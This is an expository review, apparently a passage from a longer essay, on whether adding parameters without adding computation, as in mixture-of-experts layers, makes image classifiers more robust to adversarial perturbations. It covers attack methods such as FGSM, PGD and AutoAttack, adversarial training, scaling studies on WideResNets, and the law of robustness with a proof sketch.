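# Whether Adding Parameters Without Adding Computation Makes Neural Networks More Robust to Adversarial Attack

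## Parameters, computation and adversarial attacks

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when an attacker changes the input within a set limit. It is usually tested on image classifiers, which often mislabel a photograph they had labeled correctly once an attacker changes its pixels by amounts too small to see. Larger networks tend to be more robust. But an ordinary, dense network uses all its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on every input, so a larger one both stores more parameters and does more arithmetic per input. Either difference could account for the extra robustness.

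In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022) asked whether networks with more parameters, but not necessarily more computation, are more robust. They studied the mixture of experts (MoE), a network that stores many sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each input. An operator pays for memory once per machine but for computation on every query, so robustness that came from stored parameters alone would be comparatively cheap.

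### What the attacker may change

A classifier gives every class a score and picks the highest. If it labels an input x correctly, an adversarial example is a second input z that lies within a distance ε of x and that the classifier labels wrongly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) also requires z to be a valid input, so an attacked image has to keep its pixel values inside the normal range.

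Researchers mostly measure the distance in one of two ways. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and programs usually divide it by 255 before passing it to the network. An l-infinity limit of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing them all by eight steps gives an l2 distance of about 12. An l2 limit of 1 would let the attacker change a single value from 0 to 255, or all of them by less than one step each.

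Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that such small changes do damage because they add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by ε·m·n. With 150,528 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score changes by about 47. Random noise of the same size would typically change it by about 0.12, because the effects on different inputs mostly cancel out.

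### How attacks work

For a real network the attacker needs the direction that does most harm, and the gradient supplies it. Write J for the loss, the quantity that training makes small and that grows as the network gets an input more wrong. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one full-sized step along its sign:

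x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

where y is the correct label. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this one step with ε = 0.25 made a network misclassify 89.4% of the images. FGSM's attraction is speed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is slower and stronger, because it takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) )

The projection Π moves any value outside the limit back to its edge. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at nearly the same loss. They took this as evidence that an attacker with only gradients will not do much better than PGD.

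That was somewhat optimistic. Croce and Hein traced many overestimates of robustness to standard PGD's fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks to zero when the network is very confident. Scaling up all of a network's scores by the same factor changes none of its decisions but can make the attack fail. In one published model for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), the gradient was zero for almost every input value until Croce and Hein scaled the scores down.

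Their replacement, AutoPGD, starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set checkpoints. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. Their new loss divides one gap between scores by another, so that the scale of the scores cancels. Across the models they tested under l-infinity limits, average robust accuracy (accuracy on the attacked inputs) was 54.84% under a well-tuned PGD with cross-entropy and 48.53% under AutoPGD with the new loss. Most of that six-point difference comes from the change of loss.

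AutoAttack combines four attacks: AutoPGD with each of the two losses, another gradient method named FAB, and Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. In tests on more than 50 published models, it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but two, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Croce and Hein propose it as a minimum test. Robust accuracy measured this way is still an upper estimate, since a stronger attack might succeed where these fail.

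### Training against attacks, and a measure of smoothness

The standard defence is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues wrote as a contest between two optimisations:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and δ for the attacker's change. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the inputs the attack produces. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so practitioners approximate it with a few steps of PGD. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass, so a training update with a ten-step attack takes about eleven times as much computation as one without.

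Theory needs a measure of sensitivity that does not depend on any particular attack, and the usual one is the Lipschitz constant: the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L · ‖x − z‖

holds for every pair of inputs. A small L means a smooth function. For a weighted sum of the inputs, L under the l2 distance is simply the length of the weight vector. The constant bears on robustness through the lead that the correct class has over its nearest rival. If that lead is 3, and the lead as a function of the input has a Lipschitz constant of 6, then no change shorter than 0.5 can flip the label. The guarantee is often a loose one, because L describes the steepest place anywhere, including regions that no photograph comes near. It matters here because of the law of robustness, a lower bound on L that falls as a model's parameter count rises and that takes no account of computation.

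### Why the two quantities usually rise together

A transformer, the design behind most language models and many image models, cuts its input into tokens (pieces of words, or patches of an image) and represents each one as a list of numbers, say 768 of them. Its feed-forward block multiplies that list by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to 768. The two matrices hold 2 × 768 × 3,072 = 4,718,592 weights. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the block performs about 9.44 million floating-point operations (FLOPs) per token. Doubling the middle layer to 6,144 numbers doubles both the weights and the FLOPs. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) note in *Parameters vs FLOPs* that this is why the parameter count can stand in for computation in ordinary transformers.

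Parameters and computation usually grow together by design convention, but engineers can increase either one without the other. A convolution, the main operation of older image networks, slides one small set of weights across the whole picture. A layer with 3-by-3 filters, 64 channels in and 64 out has 36,864 weights. On a grid of 56 by 56 positions, it uses each weight 3,136 times, for about 231 million FLOPs. Making the grid twice as fine in each direction quadruples the computation without adding any weights. A sparse expert layer can add parameters without a matching increase in computation, because it stores weights that most inputs don't use.

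### Inside an expert layer

An expert layer replaces the single feed-forward block with E blocks of the same shape, e₁ to e_E, and adds a router, a small matrix W that scores them for each token. In the version that Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer describe in *Switch Transformers* (2021), the router turns its scores h = Wx into probabilities, and the layer runs only the set T of the k experts with the highest ones:

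pᵢ(x) = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)

output = Σ pᵢ(x) · eᵢ(x), summed over the experts i in T

With four experts at probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and k = 2, the output is 0.5·e₁(x) + 0.3·e₂(x), and the other two experts are not run. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original sparse layer, which picks the top k experts before computing probabilities, so the two weights would be 0.625 and 0.375. That order fails at k = 1, because the one weight is always 1 and the router gets no useful gradient. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2021) therefore computes the probabilities first.

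Routers have a bad habit. Shazeer and colleagues observed that they tend to settle on the same few experts, and that the imbalance feeds itself: a favoured expert gets more training, improves faster and wins still more tokens. For a study of parameter count this is a real hazard, since experts that receive no tokens add to the total on paper and to nothing else. The usual remedy is an extra term in the training loss. Fedus and colleagues use

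balancing loss = α · E · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ

where fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it, and α is 0.01. Perfectly even routing makes E · Σ fᵢPᵢ equal to 1. If 32 experts collapse to one, it approaches 32. Many implementations also cap the number of tokens an expert accepts from each batch, and the surplus tokens skip the layer.

Using the block sizes above, and leaving out small terms such as biases, one layer comes to this:

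| | Plain block | 2 experts, k = 2 | 32 experts, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 4,718,592 | 9,438,720 | 151,019,520 |
| Active parameters per token | 4,718,592 | 9,438,720 | 9,461,760 |
| FLOPs per token | 9.44 million | 18.88 million | 18.92 million |

Going from 2 to 32 experts multiplies the total number of parameters by sixteen and raises computation by about a quarter of one percent, all of it in the router. The router's computation grows with the number of experts, and at these sizes it would match that of the two active experts once the layer had 12,288 experts. The plain block uses only half as much computation as either expert layer, so a dense network with plain blocks is not a computation-matched baseline for an MoE with k = 2. The two-expert layer is a better baseline because both of its experts run on every token, which makes it effectively a dense layer.

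The saving in computation also depends on whether k stays fixed as experts are added. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) plotted the FLOPs of an image network with 2 to 32 experts in a layer. FLOPs stayed nearly flat when one expert ran on each input, but when half of the experts ran, FLOPs rose much as they did with all of them running.

Memory layers, like experts, can store idle parameters. These layers, which Berges, Oğuz and colleagues scaled up in *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), hold millions of trainable entries and fetch only the few that best match each token. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the Engram module, which instead uses the last few tokens to look up entries directly in a table.

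### What a fair test holds fixed

The question is whether robust accuracy goes up when the number of experts increases but k, the size of each expert and the rest of the network stay the same. The test is to train every version on the same data for the same number of steps, then attack each with the same strong attack at the same limits.

Shazeer and colleagues ran the language-modelling counterpart of this experiment in 2017. They increased the number of experts from 4 to 4,096 while keeping four active and using about 8 million multiply-and-add operations per word. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell by 24%. Adding parameters without adding computation can therefore improve language modelling, but this result does not show whether it improves robustness. Even in language modelling, extra parameters do not always substitute for computation. Abnar and colleagues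 found that among models with equal training loss, the sparser ones did worse on reading comprehension.

The condition about data matters because scaling studies, such as that of Abnar and colleagues, usually fix the total training computation, so a model that uses less computation per token trains on more tokens. That is a sensible way to allocate computation, but here it would mix the effect of parameters with the effect of data.

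An attack with identical settings could also be weaker against an MoE than against a dense network, which would make the MoE look more robust than it is. Gradients pass through the router's probabilities, but the choice of which experts run is discrete, so gradients don't measure how the output would change if different experts ran. Attacks with adaptive steps and attacks without gradients can partly check for this.

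Any comparison of robustness has to report clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered inputs. A classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly smooth but useless. A more common problem is that a model may do better under attack only because it is a better classifier overall. Suppose one model scores 80% on clean images and 40% under attack, and another scores 84% and 42%. The attack halves the accuracy of both, so the second model's two-point lead under attack may only reflect its higher clean accuracy. Extra experts do make better classifiers. In the vision models of Puigcerver and colleagues, going from 2 to 32 experts at nearly constant computation cut the error on unaltered photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, from 18.9% to 17.8%.

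## What larger dense image classifiers gain, and what they pay

Most of the evidence on size and robustness comes from CIFAR-10, a small benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel images. Researchers usually let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8/255, and they test dense convolutional networks trained against PGD. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best robust accuracy under these rules rose from 44% for Mądry and colleagues' network to 71% in 2023. The best networks are often very large, but researchers also adopted better loss functions and used far more training data over the same period, so this history alone doesn't show how much of the rise came from size.

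### What growth buys

Mądry and colleagues gave an intuitive reason to expect that robustness needs a bigger network. A robust classifier has to separate small boxes around the data points, rather than just the points themselves, because every input within the limit should get the same label. The boundary between boxes can be much more complicated. To test this on MNIST, they started with a tiny network (2 filters in its first convolution, 4 in its second, 64 hidden units) and kept doubling it. Under PGD training, the small networks gave every image the same label, although they could learn the digits from unaltered images. As the networks grew, the loss on attacked images fell. Bubeck and Sellke later compared these results with their law of robustness.

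On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made a residual network ten times wider. It reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack. Giving a convolution ten times as many input and output channels multiplies both its weights and its arithmetic by a hundred.

Much of the later work uses this wide design, called WideResNet. In a name such as WRN-28-10, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width multiplier. The network's three stages work on grids of 32 by 32, 16 by 16 and 8 by 8 positions, and the number of channels doubles each time the grid's width and height halve. Each stage consists of residual blocks, which apply two convolutions to their input and add the result to that input. Debenedetti and colleagues report that WRN-28-10 has 36 million parameters and uses 10.5 billion FLOPs per image, while WRN-70-16 has 266 million parameters and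 uses 77.6 billion FLOPs. Both use about 290 FLOPs per parameter.

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) varied depth and width separately across 12 network sizes. They trained each size once on CIFAR-10 alone and once with 500,000 extra images, then attacked the trained networks with AutoPGD and a second strong gradient attack. Five of the sizes show the pattern. The parameter and FLOP counts here are calculated from the layer shapes.

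| Network | Parameters | FLOPs per image | Clean / robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 only | Clean / robust accuracy, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 10.5 billion | 84.85% / 50.80% | 90.93% / 58.41% |
| WRN-46-10 | 66 million | 19.0 billion | 85.98% / 52.02% | 91.71% / 59.40% |
| WRN-28-20 | 146 million | 41.8 billion | 86.87% / 51.78% | 91.63% / 59.90% |
| WRN-46-15 | 147 million | 42.7 billion | 86.73% / 52.74% | 91.78% / 60.56% |
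| WRN-46-20 | 262 million | 75.8 billion | 87.22% / 53.24% | 92.08% / 61.14% |

From the smallest network to the largest, parameters and computation both rise about sevenfold, while robust accuracy rises by 2.4 points without the extra images and 2.7 with them. The gain is real, since ten trainings of the smallest network varied by only about 0.2 points, but it is small for the computation it requires. The extra images alone add 7.6 points to the smallest network without adding computation when it runs. Averaging the weights over the course of training also adds no computation at run time, and it raises robust accuracy by 1.4 points in the runs without extra images.

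Some of the gain in robust accuracy from size comes from better classification of clean images. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of correctly labelled images that stay correctly labelled under attack. Without extra images, this share rises from 59.9% to 61.0%, so higher clean accuracy alone would account for about 1.4 of the 2.4 points gained. (The split is rough, because the smallest network's clean accuracy varied by more than a point between trainings.) With extra images, the share rises from 64.2% to 66.4%, and clean accuracy accounts for only about 0.7 of the 2.7 points, so at least in this case the larger networks do resist attacks better.

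The gain also appears under AutoAttack. With their best recipe and extra images, Gowal and colleagues got 62.80% from WRN-28-10 and 65.88% from WRN-70-16. A weaker attack can badly overstate robustness at this scale. Another WRN-70-16 they trained with a different loss scored 71.08% against 20 steps of PGD but only 60.63% against their stronger attacks.

The ImageNet evidence is about depth. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained residual networks of 152 to 638 layers entirely on attacked images. Robust accuracy against 2,000 steps of PGD rose from 42.2% at 152 layers to 46.7% at 638. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 but had to produce one particular wrong label, chosen at random from the 1,000 classes. This is harder than causing just any mistake, so these scores can't be compared directly with those on CIFAR-10.

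Using many attack steps mattered because a 152-layer network trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images kept 56.2% accuracy against 10 steps but only 20.9% against 2,000. The 638-layer network lost just 0.4 points between 500 and 2,000 steps.

Xie and Yuille concluded that adversarial training needs depth more than ordinary training does. Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy with adversarial training, but only 0.5 points of clean accuracy with ordinary training. However, the adversarially trained networks also improved on clean images, from 62.1% accuracy at 152 layers to 67.2% at 638, a larger gain than in their robust accuracy. The share of correctly classified images that were still classified correctly under attack rose only from about 68% to 69.5%. It seems that the smaller network was too small to fit its attacked training images, and that adding layers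 made it a better classifier in general.

### Wider networks are less steady

A wider network can label more images correctly even though its labels are easier to alter by changing the images. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) separated these two effects in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* They define perturbation stability as the share of images whose predicted label stays the same under every allowed change, whether or not that label is correct. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if its label is both correct and stable.

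Their training loss puts a price on each part:

J(θ, x, y) + λ · [ max over allowed δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) − J(θ, x, y) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the bracket is the extra loss an attacker can cause. Setting λ = 1 gives standard adversarial training, and a larger λ increases stability but lowers clean accuracy. TRADES, a widely used variant, replaces the bracket with a measure of how much the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images differ. Practitioners often tuned λ on a small network and then used the same value for a large one.

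Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer WideResNets with TRADES at three widths and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. The upper half of the table uses one λ for all widths, and the lower half uses the λ that gave each width its best robust accuracy.

| Width | λ | Clean accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
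| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.78% | 71.92% | 48.01% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

With λ fixed at 6, stability falls as width grows, and the widest network is slightly less robust than the middle one. With λ tuned for each width, the widest network is the most robust. All three then have almost exactly the same stability, 72%, and the wider ones are more robust because they mislabel fewer of their stable images. The narrowest network mislabels a third of them, and the widest about a fifth.

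The instability is real, but a better training setting can offset it. Comparing sizes at only one setting can therefore rank them in the wrong order. Going from width 5 to width 10 quadruples both parameters and computation, and robust accuracy falls by 0.3 points or rises by 0.8, depending on λ. The order also reverses under standard adversarial training, where width 10 trails width 5 by 0.8 points at λ = 1 and leads by 1.7 at λ = 2.

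Tuning λ separately for each large network takes a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues avoided most of it by using a small network to find the best ratio between the two parts of the loss, then adjusting λ during the large network's training to keep that ratio. For width 10, this took 50 GPU-hours instead of 192 and gave the same robust accuracy. With extra unlabelled images and the adjusted λ, doubling the width of a 28-layer network raised robust accuracy against AutoAttack from 60.02% to 61.84%.

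Their theoretical explanation is a bound on the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of the loss within the attacker's reach. For a fully connected network with H layers of width m, the bound grows in proportion to √(mH). The proof assumes that training keeps the weights close to their random starting values. A related theorem appears in Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*. For a network with random Gaussian weights, they bound the expected Lipschitz constant by

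L ≤ Π ( √hⱼ₋₁ + √hⱼ ) · σⱼ, multiplied over the layers j

where hⱼ is the width of layer j and σⱼ the spread of its weights. The bound rises with width, and exponentially with depth.

These upper bounds allow a large network to be steep, but they don't prove that a trained one is. Because they are upper bounds, they also don't contradict the law of robustness, which is a lower bound. Measurements are stronger evidence here. Wu and colleagues recorded the largest input gradients that the attacks encountered during training, and these were generally larger in wider networks.

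### Fitted laws and a ceiling

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) describes it as unresolved whether scale does more good or harm in language models. In adversarially trained image classifiers, scale mostly helps, and the dispute is about its drawbacks.

Debenedetti and colleagues put that price very high. They trained 320 WideResNets in four sizes, from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, and varied the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps, the length of training and the use of a million synthetic images. They sorted the runs by training computation, took the run with the best AutoAttack accuracy in each range, and fitted a power law:

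robust accuracy = C · (training FLOPs)^0.01

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which would take a network from 60% to 61.4%. Carbon emissions grew with an exponent of 0.95, so the same increase in computation would multiply them by about nine.

This curve is a poor guide to what other training recipes can reach. The best of the 320 networks scored 60.14%, well below the 71% that others had published. When Debenedetti and colleagues copied the set-up of a published WRN-70-16, they got 59.92% instead of the reported 63.58%, and careful checks of their code did not remove the difference. The fit explains about three quarters of the variation (R² = 0.76), and they give no confidence intervals. They also found that scaling was much better with extra data, and that model size mattered more once synthetic images were available.

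Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, pursued the data. They trained eight WideResNets, of 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, with almost no repeats. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. Their measure of quality was FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where zero is best. They fitted the loss, which mixes performance on clean and attacked images, as

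L = A / N^α + B · (1 + FID)^ζ / D^β + E · (1 + FID)^ε

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The exponent ε is one of these constants, not the attacker's limit. A larger network shrinks the first term, and more images shrink the second. The third remains no matter how large N and D become, and only better images reduce it.

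The law predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited scale. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy under AutoAttack also levels off at about 90%. The attack had changed roughly one picture in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted. Part of the gap to 100% therefore comes from a flaw in the test. The human study was small, though, and the agreement between the two figures is suggestive at most.

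Reaching that level by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs of training, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading GPUs of the time. The largest training run behind this estimate used a little over 10²¹ FLOPs. Because the extrapolation covers almost nine orders of magnitude, it is safer to read the figure as a sign that the goal is impractical with these methods than as a forecast.

The law was more useful at ordinary scale, where it showed that earlier record-holders had allocated their computation badly. With high-quality images, a tenfold increase in training computation should go into a network about 3.6 times as large and a dataset about 2.7 times as large. With poor images, more of the increase should go into the network, because extra images help less. Bartoldson and colleagues used the law to train a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters. With the same amount of training computation,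 it beat an earlier record-holder, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, by about one point of AutoAttack accuracy, and it needs 70% less computation per image.

Their largest network, WRN-94-16, trained on 300 million synthetic images and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the best result at the time. Its layer shapes imply about 366 million parameters and 107 billion FLOPs per image. It improves on the 79-million-parameter network by about two percentage points, using more than four times the parameters and computation.

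These results don't separate the effect of parameters from that of computation, even though N in the fitted law is the parameter count. All eight networks have the same proportions as the ones in the table from Gowal and colleagues and perform about 290 FLOPs per parameter, so replacing N with FLOPs per image would change the constant A but leave the fit essentially as good. The same problem affects Debenedetti and colleagues' finding that parameter count was among the best predictors of robust accuracy, because parameter count and computation per image are almost proportional across their four model sizes.

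### When parameters and computation part company

The ratio of parameters to computation changes when only one stage of a WideResNet grows. In WRN-34-10, every residual block after the first in its stage performs about 0.94 billion FLOPs, because the extra channels in later stages offset the smaller grid. But such a block has 0.46 million weights in the first stage and 7.4 million in the last. Moving one from the last stage to the first therefore removes about seven million parameters while keeping computation nearly the same.

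Huang and colleagues trained 125 versions of WRN-34-10, with 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each of its three stages, and tested them against a 20-step PGD attack. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robust accuracy, but removing them from the last stage raised it, even though a last-stage block uses the same computation as an earlier one and has far more parameters. The best version had 9, 7 and 1 blocks, while the standard network, with 5 in each stage, ranked 45th.

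Reducing the last stage's width also worked. The table compares the main variants, which all have 34 layers except the one with altered depths. The FLOPs are again calculated from the layer shapes.

| Network | Parameters | FLOPs per image | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, widths 10-10-10 | 46 million | 13.3 billion | about 52% |
| Depths 9-7-1 | 22 million | 15.2 billion | about 54% |
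| Widths 10-10-4 | 17 million | 9.6 billion | 55.0% |
| Widths 5-5-2 | 4.3 million | 2.4 billion | 54.1% |
| Widths 12-12-12 | 66 million | 19.2 billion | 53.1% |
| Widths 20-20-8 | 68 million | 38.3 billion | 55.4% |

The network with widths 5-5-2 has less than a tenth of the standard network's parameters and uses under a fifth of its computation, but it is more robust. Parameter count is therefore a bad predictor of robustness when the network's shape can vary. Computation is only a slightly better one. The networks with more than 80 million parameters all had at least 19 blocks, so they used more computation than the 9-7-1 network, yet Huang and colleagues found them less robust than some networks with about 20 million parameters.

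The last two rows come from a comparison in which Huang and colleagues matched parameter counts for fairness, but one network uses twice the computation of the other. This makes it close to a test of added computation at a fixed parameter count. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the network with more computation led by 0.6 to 1.6 points, depending on the training method, and the lead was smallest with 500,000 extra images.

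But the two networks also differ in shape, which alone can produce a gap of this size. In the table from Gowal and colleagues, WRN-28-20 and WRN-46-15 have nearly equal parameter counts and FLOPs, yet the deeper network, WRN-46-15, is 0.96 points more robust without extra images and 0.66 points more robust with them. A lead of about a point between networks of different shapes therefore can't be attributed to either parameter count or FLOPs.

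Huang and colleagues attribute the benefit of a small last stage to smoothness. For each test image, they measured the largest change in output that PGD produced relative to the change in input, then averaged the results. Shrinking the last stage lowered this average for the whole network. Shrinking the first stage made that stage's blocks smoother, but not the network as a whole. They suggest that the last stage matters most because it is closest to the output. But a network with the last stage removed altogether scored two points lower than the standard network.

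The pattern extends to some other designs. A reshaped VGG-11, an older type of convolutional network, had 37% fewer parameters than the original and gained 0.8 points under AutoAttack. *RobArch* (2023) reports that networks based on ResNet-50 also became more robust when depth increased over the first three of their four stages and dropped sharply in the last. But combining such rules doesn't always help. In the same experiments, combining three width settings that had each looked best on their own made the network less robust.

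These experiments are only indirect evidence about mixtures of experts. They show that parameters in the wrong part of a dense network can make it less robust, at least with a fixed training recipe and little data. But a dense network uses all its parameters on every input, so reshaping one can't show the effect of weights that go unused on most inputs.

Computation is easier to isolate, because a model can use more of it with the same weights. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) does this with vision-language models, which take both images and text, by using more computation on each query, for instance through a longer prompt. The extra computation improved results on clean data but not necessarily on attacked data. Large gains under attack depended on training, such as adversarial training, that let the model apply a security instruction to an attacked input. Most of the models were small,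 but robustness rose while the parameter count stayed fixed, so at least some of the robustness that larger dense networks gain could come from the extra computation they do on each input.

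## Why a smooth fit to data takes many parameters

Parameters are hard to separate from computation in experiments on dense networks, but one line of theory concerns parameters alone. It began when Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) conjectured, in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, that a two-layer network with k neurons that perfectly fits n data points must, for most datasets, have a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n/k). A smooth fit would then need roughly one neuron per data point. A fit that need not be smooth takes far fewer, since one neuron for every d data points is enough when each input consists of d numbers.

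Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a much more general version, the law of robustness. It covers almost any model with p parameters, including deep networks. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

L ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

where L is the model's Lipschitz constant under the l2 distance, σ² is the amount of noise in the labels, and ε is how far the training error lies below that noise. A model needs roughly n parameters to fit n labels at all. With only that many, L must be at least of order √d. Bringing L down to a constant takes about nd parameters, or d times as many. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so √d is 28 and nd is 47 million.

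### What the theorem assumes

The training examples must be independent draws from one distribution, with labels between −1 and 1, and the error is the mean squared error. The labels must also contain some noise, variation that the input doesn't explain. Even a model that predicted the true average label for every input would have an error of σ², the variance of this noise, so a model can only get below σ² by fitting some of the noise in its training set. Without noise the law would be false, because a small smooth model could fit the labels perfectly if they followed a smooth rule it could express. The bound doesn't apply to a model whose training stops when its error reaches the noise level.

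The assumption that gives the theorem its name, isoperimetry, is about the inputs. It requires every smooth function to be nearly constant on them:

Pr( |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp( −d·t² / (2cL²) )

Here c is a constant that depends on the distribution. With d = 784, c = 1 and L = 1, a function stays within 0.2 of its average on all but about three inputs in ten million. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere behave this way. So do points on some curved surfaces inside a larger space, with the surface's own dimension in place of d. A smooth function could hardly separate cats from dogs on a single distribution of this kind, so the theorem allows a mixture of them, such as one per class, as long as their number is small compared with nε².

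The weights must also be bounded by some polynomial in n and d. Otherwise a single parameter with enough digits could pick out any function from an enormous list. Bubeck and Sellke used this trick to build a three-layer network that breaks the law. Two-layer networks don't need the bound, at least for common activations. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the original conjecture, up to one logarithmic factor, for ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) and every other activation made of straight pieces.

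Finally, the model's output must vary smoothly with its weights. Moving the weight vector by a distance r must change the output by at most J·r for every input. J can be very large, because it enters the bound only through a logarithm. Ordinary networks with bounded weights and bounded inputs meet this condition. The formal statement also requires d to be large compared with cL²σ²/ε², but a slightly weaker bound holds without that.

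### The proof in three steps

Suppose each label is +1 or −1, chosen by a coin flip, and the model must match every label exactly. Consider one function f, fixed before the data is drawn. To fit the labels, f must equal 1 at about half of the points and −1 at the rest. A smooth function is close to its average almost everywhere, so f takes at least one of these two values very rarely. The region where f takes that value has probability at most exp(−d/L²), up to constants. For f to fit the data, about n/2 independent points must all fall inside that region, which happens with probability of about exp(−nd/L²).

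A model class contains many functions, and any of them might fit the data by luck. If there are N functions, the chance that at least one fits by luck is at most N times the chance for a single function, by the union bound.

The last step is to count the functions. A network with p parameters has infinitely many possible settings, but nearby settings give nearly the same outputs, so it is enough to check a fine grid of them. If W is the diameter of the region of allowed weights, the grid needs at most (1 + 60WJ/ε)^p points, which is exp(p) apart from a logarithmic factor in the exponent. The chance that any smooth function in the class fits the labels is then about

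exp( p − nd/L² )

This is negligible unless p is at least about nd/L², and rearranging gives the law. Each additional data point therefore requires about d/L² more parameters. For MNIST, that is 784 parameters per image at L = 1 and one per image at L = 28.

For approximate fits, Bubeck and Sellke split each label into its predictable part and its noise zᵢ. If a model's error is ε below the noise level, its outputs almost certainly correlate with the noise, with the average of f(xᵢ)·zᵢ being at least ε/4. A single smooth function does this with a probability of at most about exp(−ε²nd/(10⁴cL²)), and the same counting argument then applies. Because of the factor of 10⁴, the floor that the proof guarantees for MNIST with p = n is at most 0.28, a hundredth of the 28 above. The theorem shows how smoothness scales with size, but its constants are too loose to be of much use for a particular network.

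The scaling can hardly be improved. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost certainly at least a distance of 1 apart, so a function can have a bump of height yᵢ at each training point that falls to zero before the next point. This function is smooth and fits every label. Storing it takes n(d + 1) numbers, since each point has d coordinates and one label. Projecting the inputs onto fewer dimensions first saves parameters but makes the function steeper, in almost exactly the proportion that the law allows.

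This construction also suggests that a smooth fit might need little computation. If each bump has a radius of one half, at most one bump is non-zero at any input. A program that has found the nearest stored point needs to evaluate only that point's bump, and can ignore the rest of its parameters. The function has no jumps, because each bump reaches zero at its edge. An expert layer is similar, but it has to learn which expert to use for each input, and its experts' outputs may differ where it switches from one to another.

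### Numbers for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments, in a discussion they call highly speculative. Robust accuracy in those experiments jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at roughly 3 million. To apply the law, Bubeck and Sellke replaced the 784 pixels with an effective dimension, since handwritten digits fill only a small part of the space of possible images. They took this dimension to be between 15 and 150, which gives an nd of 10⁶ to 10⁷. Published estimates of MNIST's dimension are slightly above 10.

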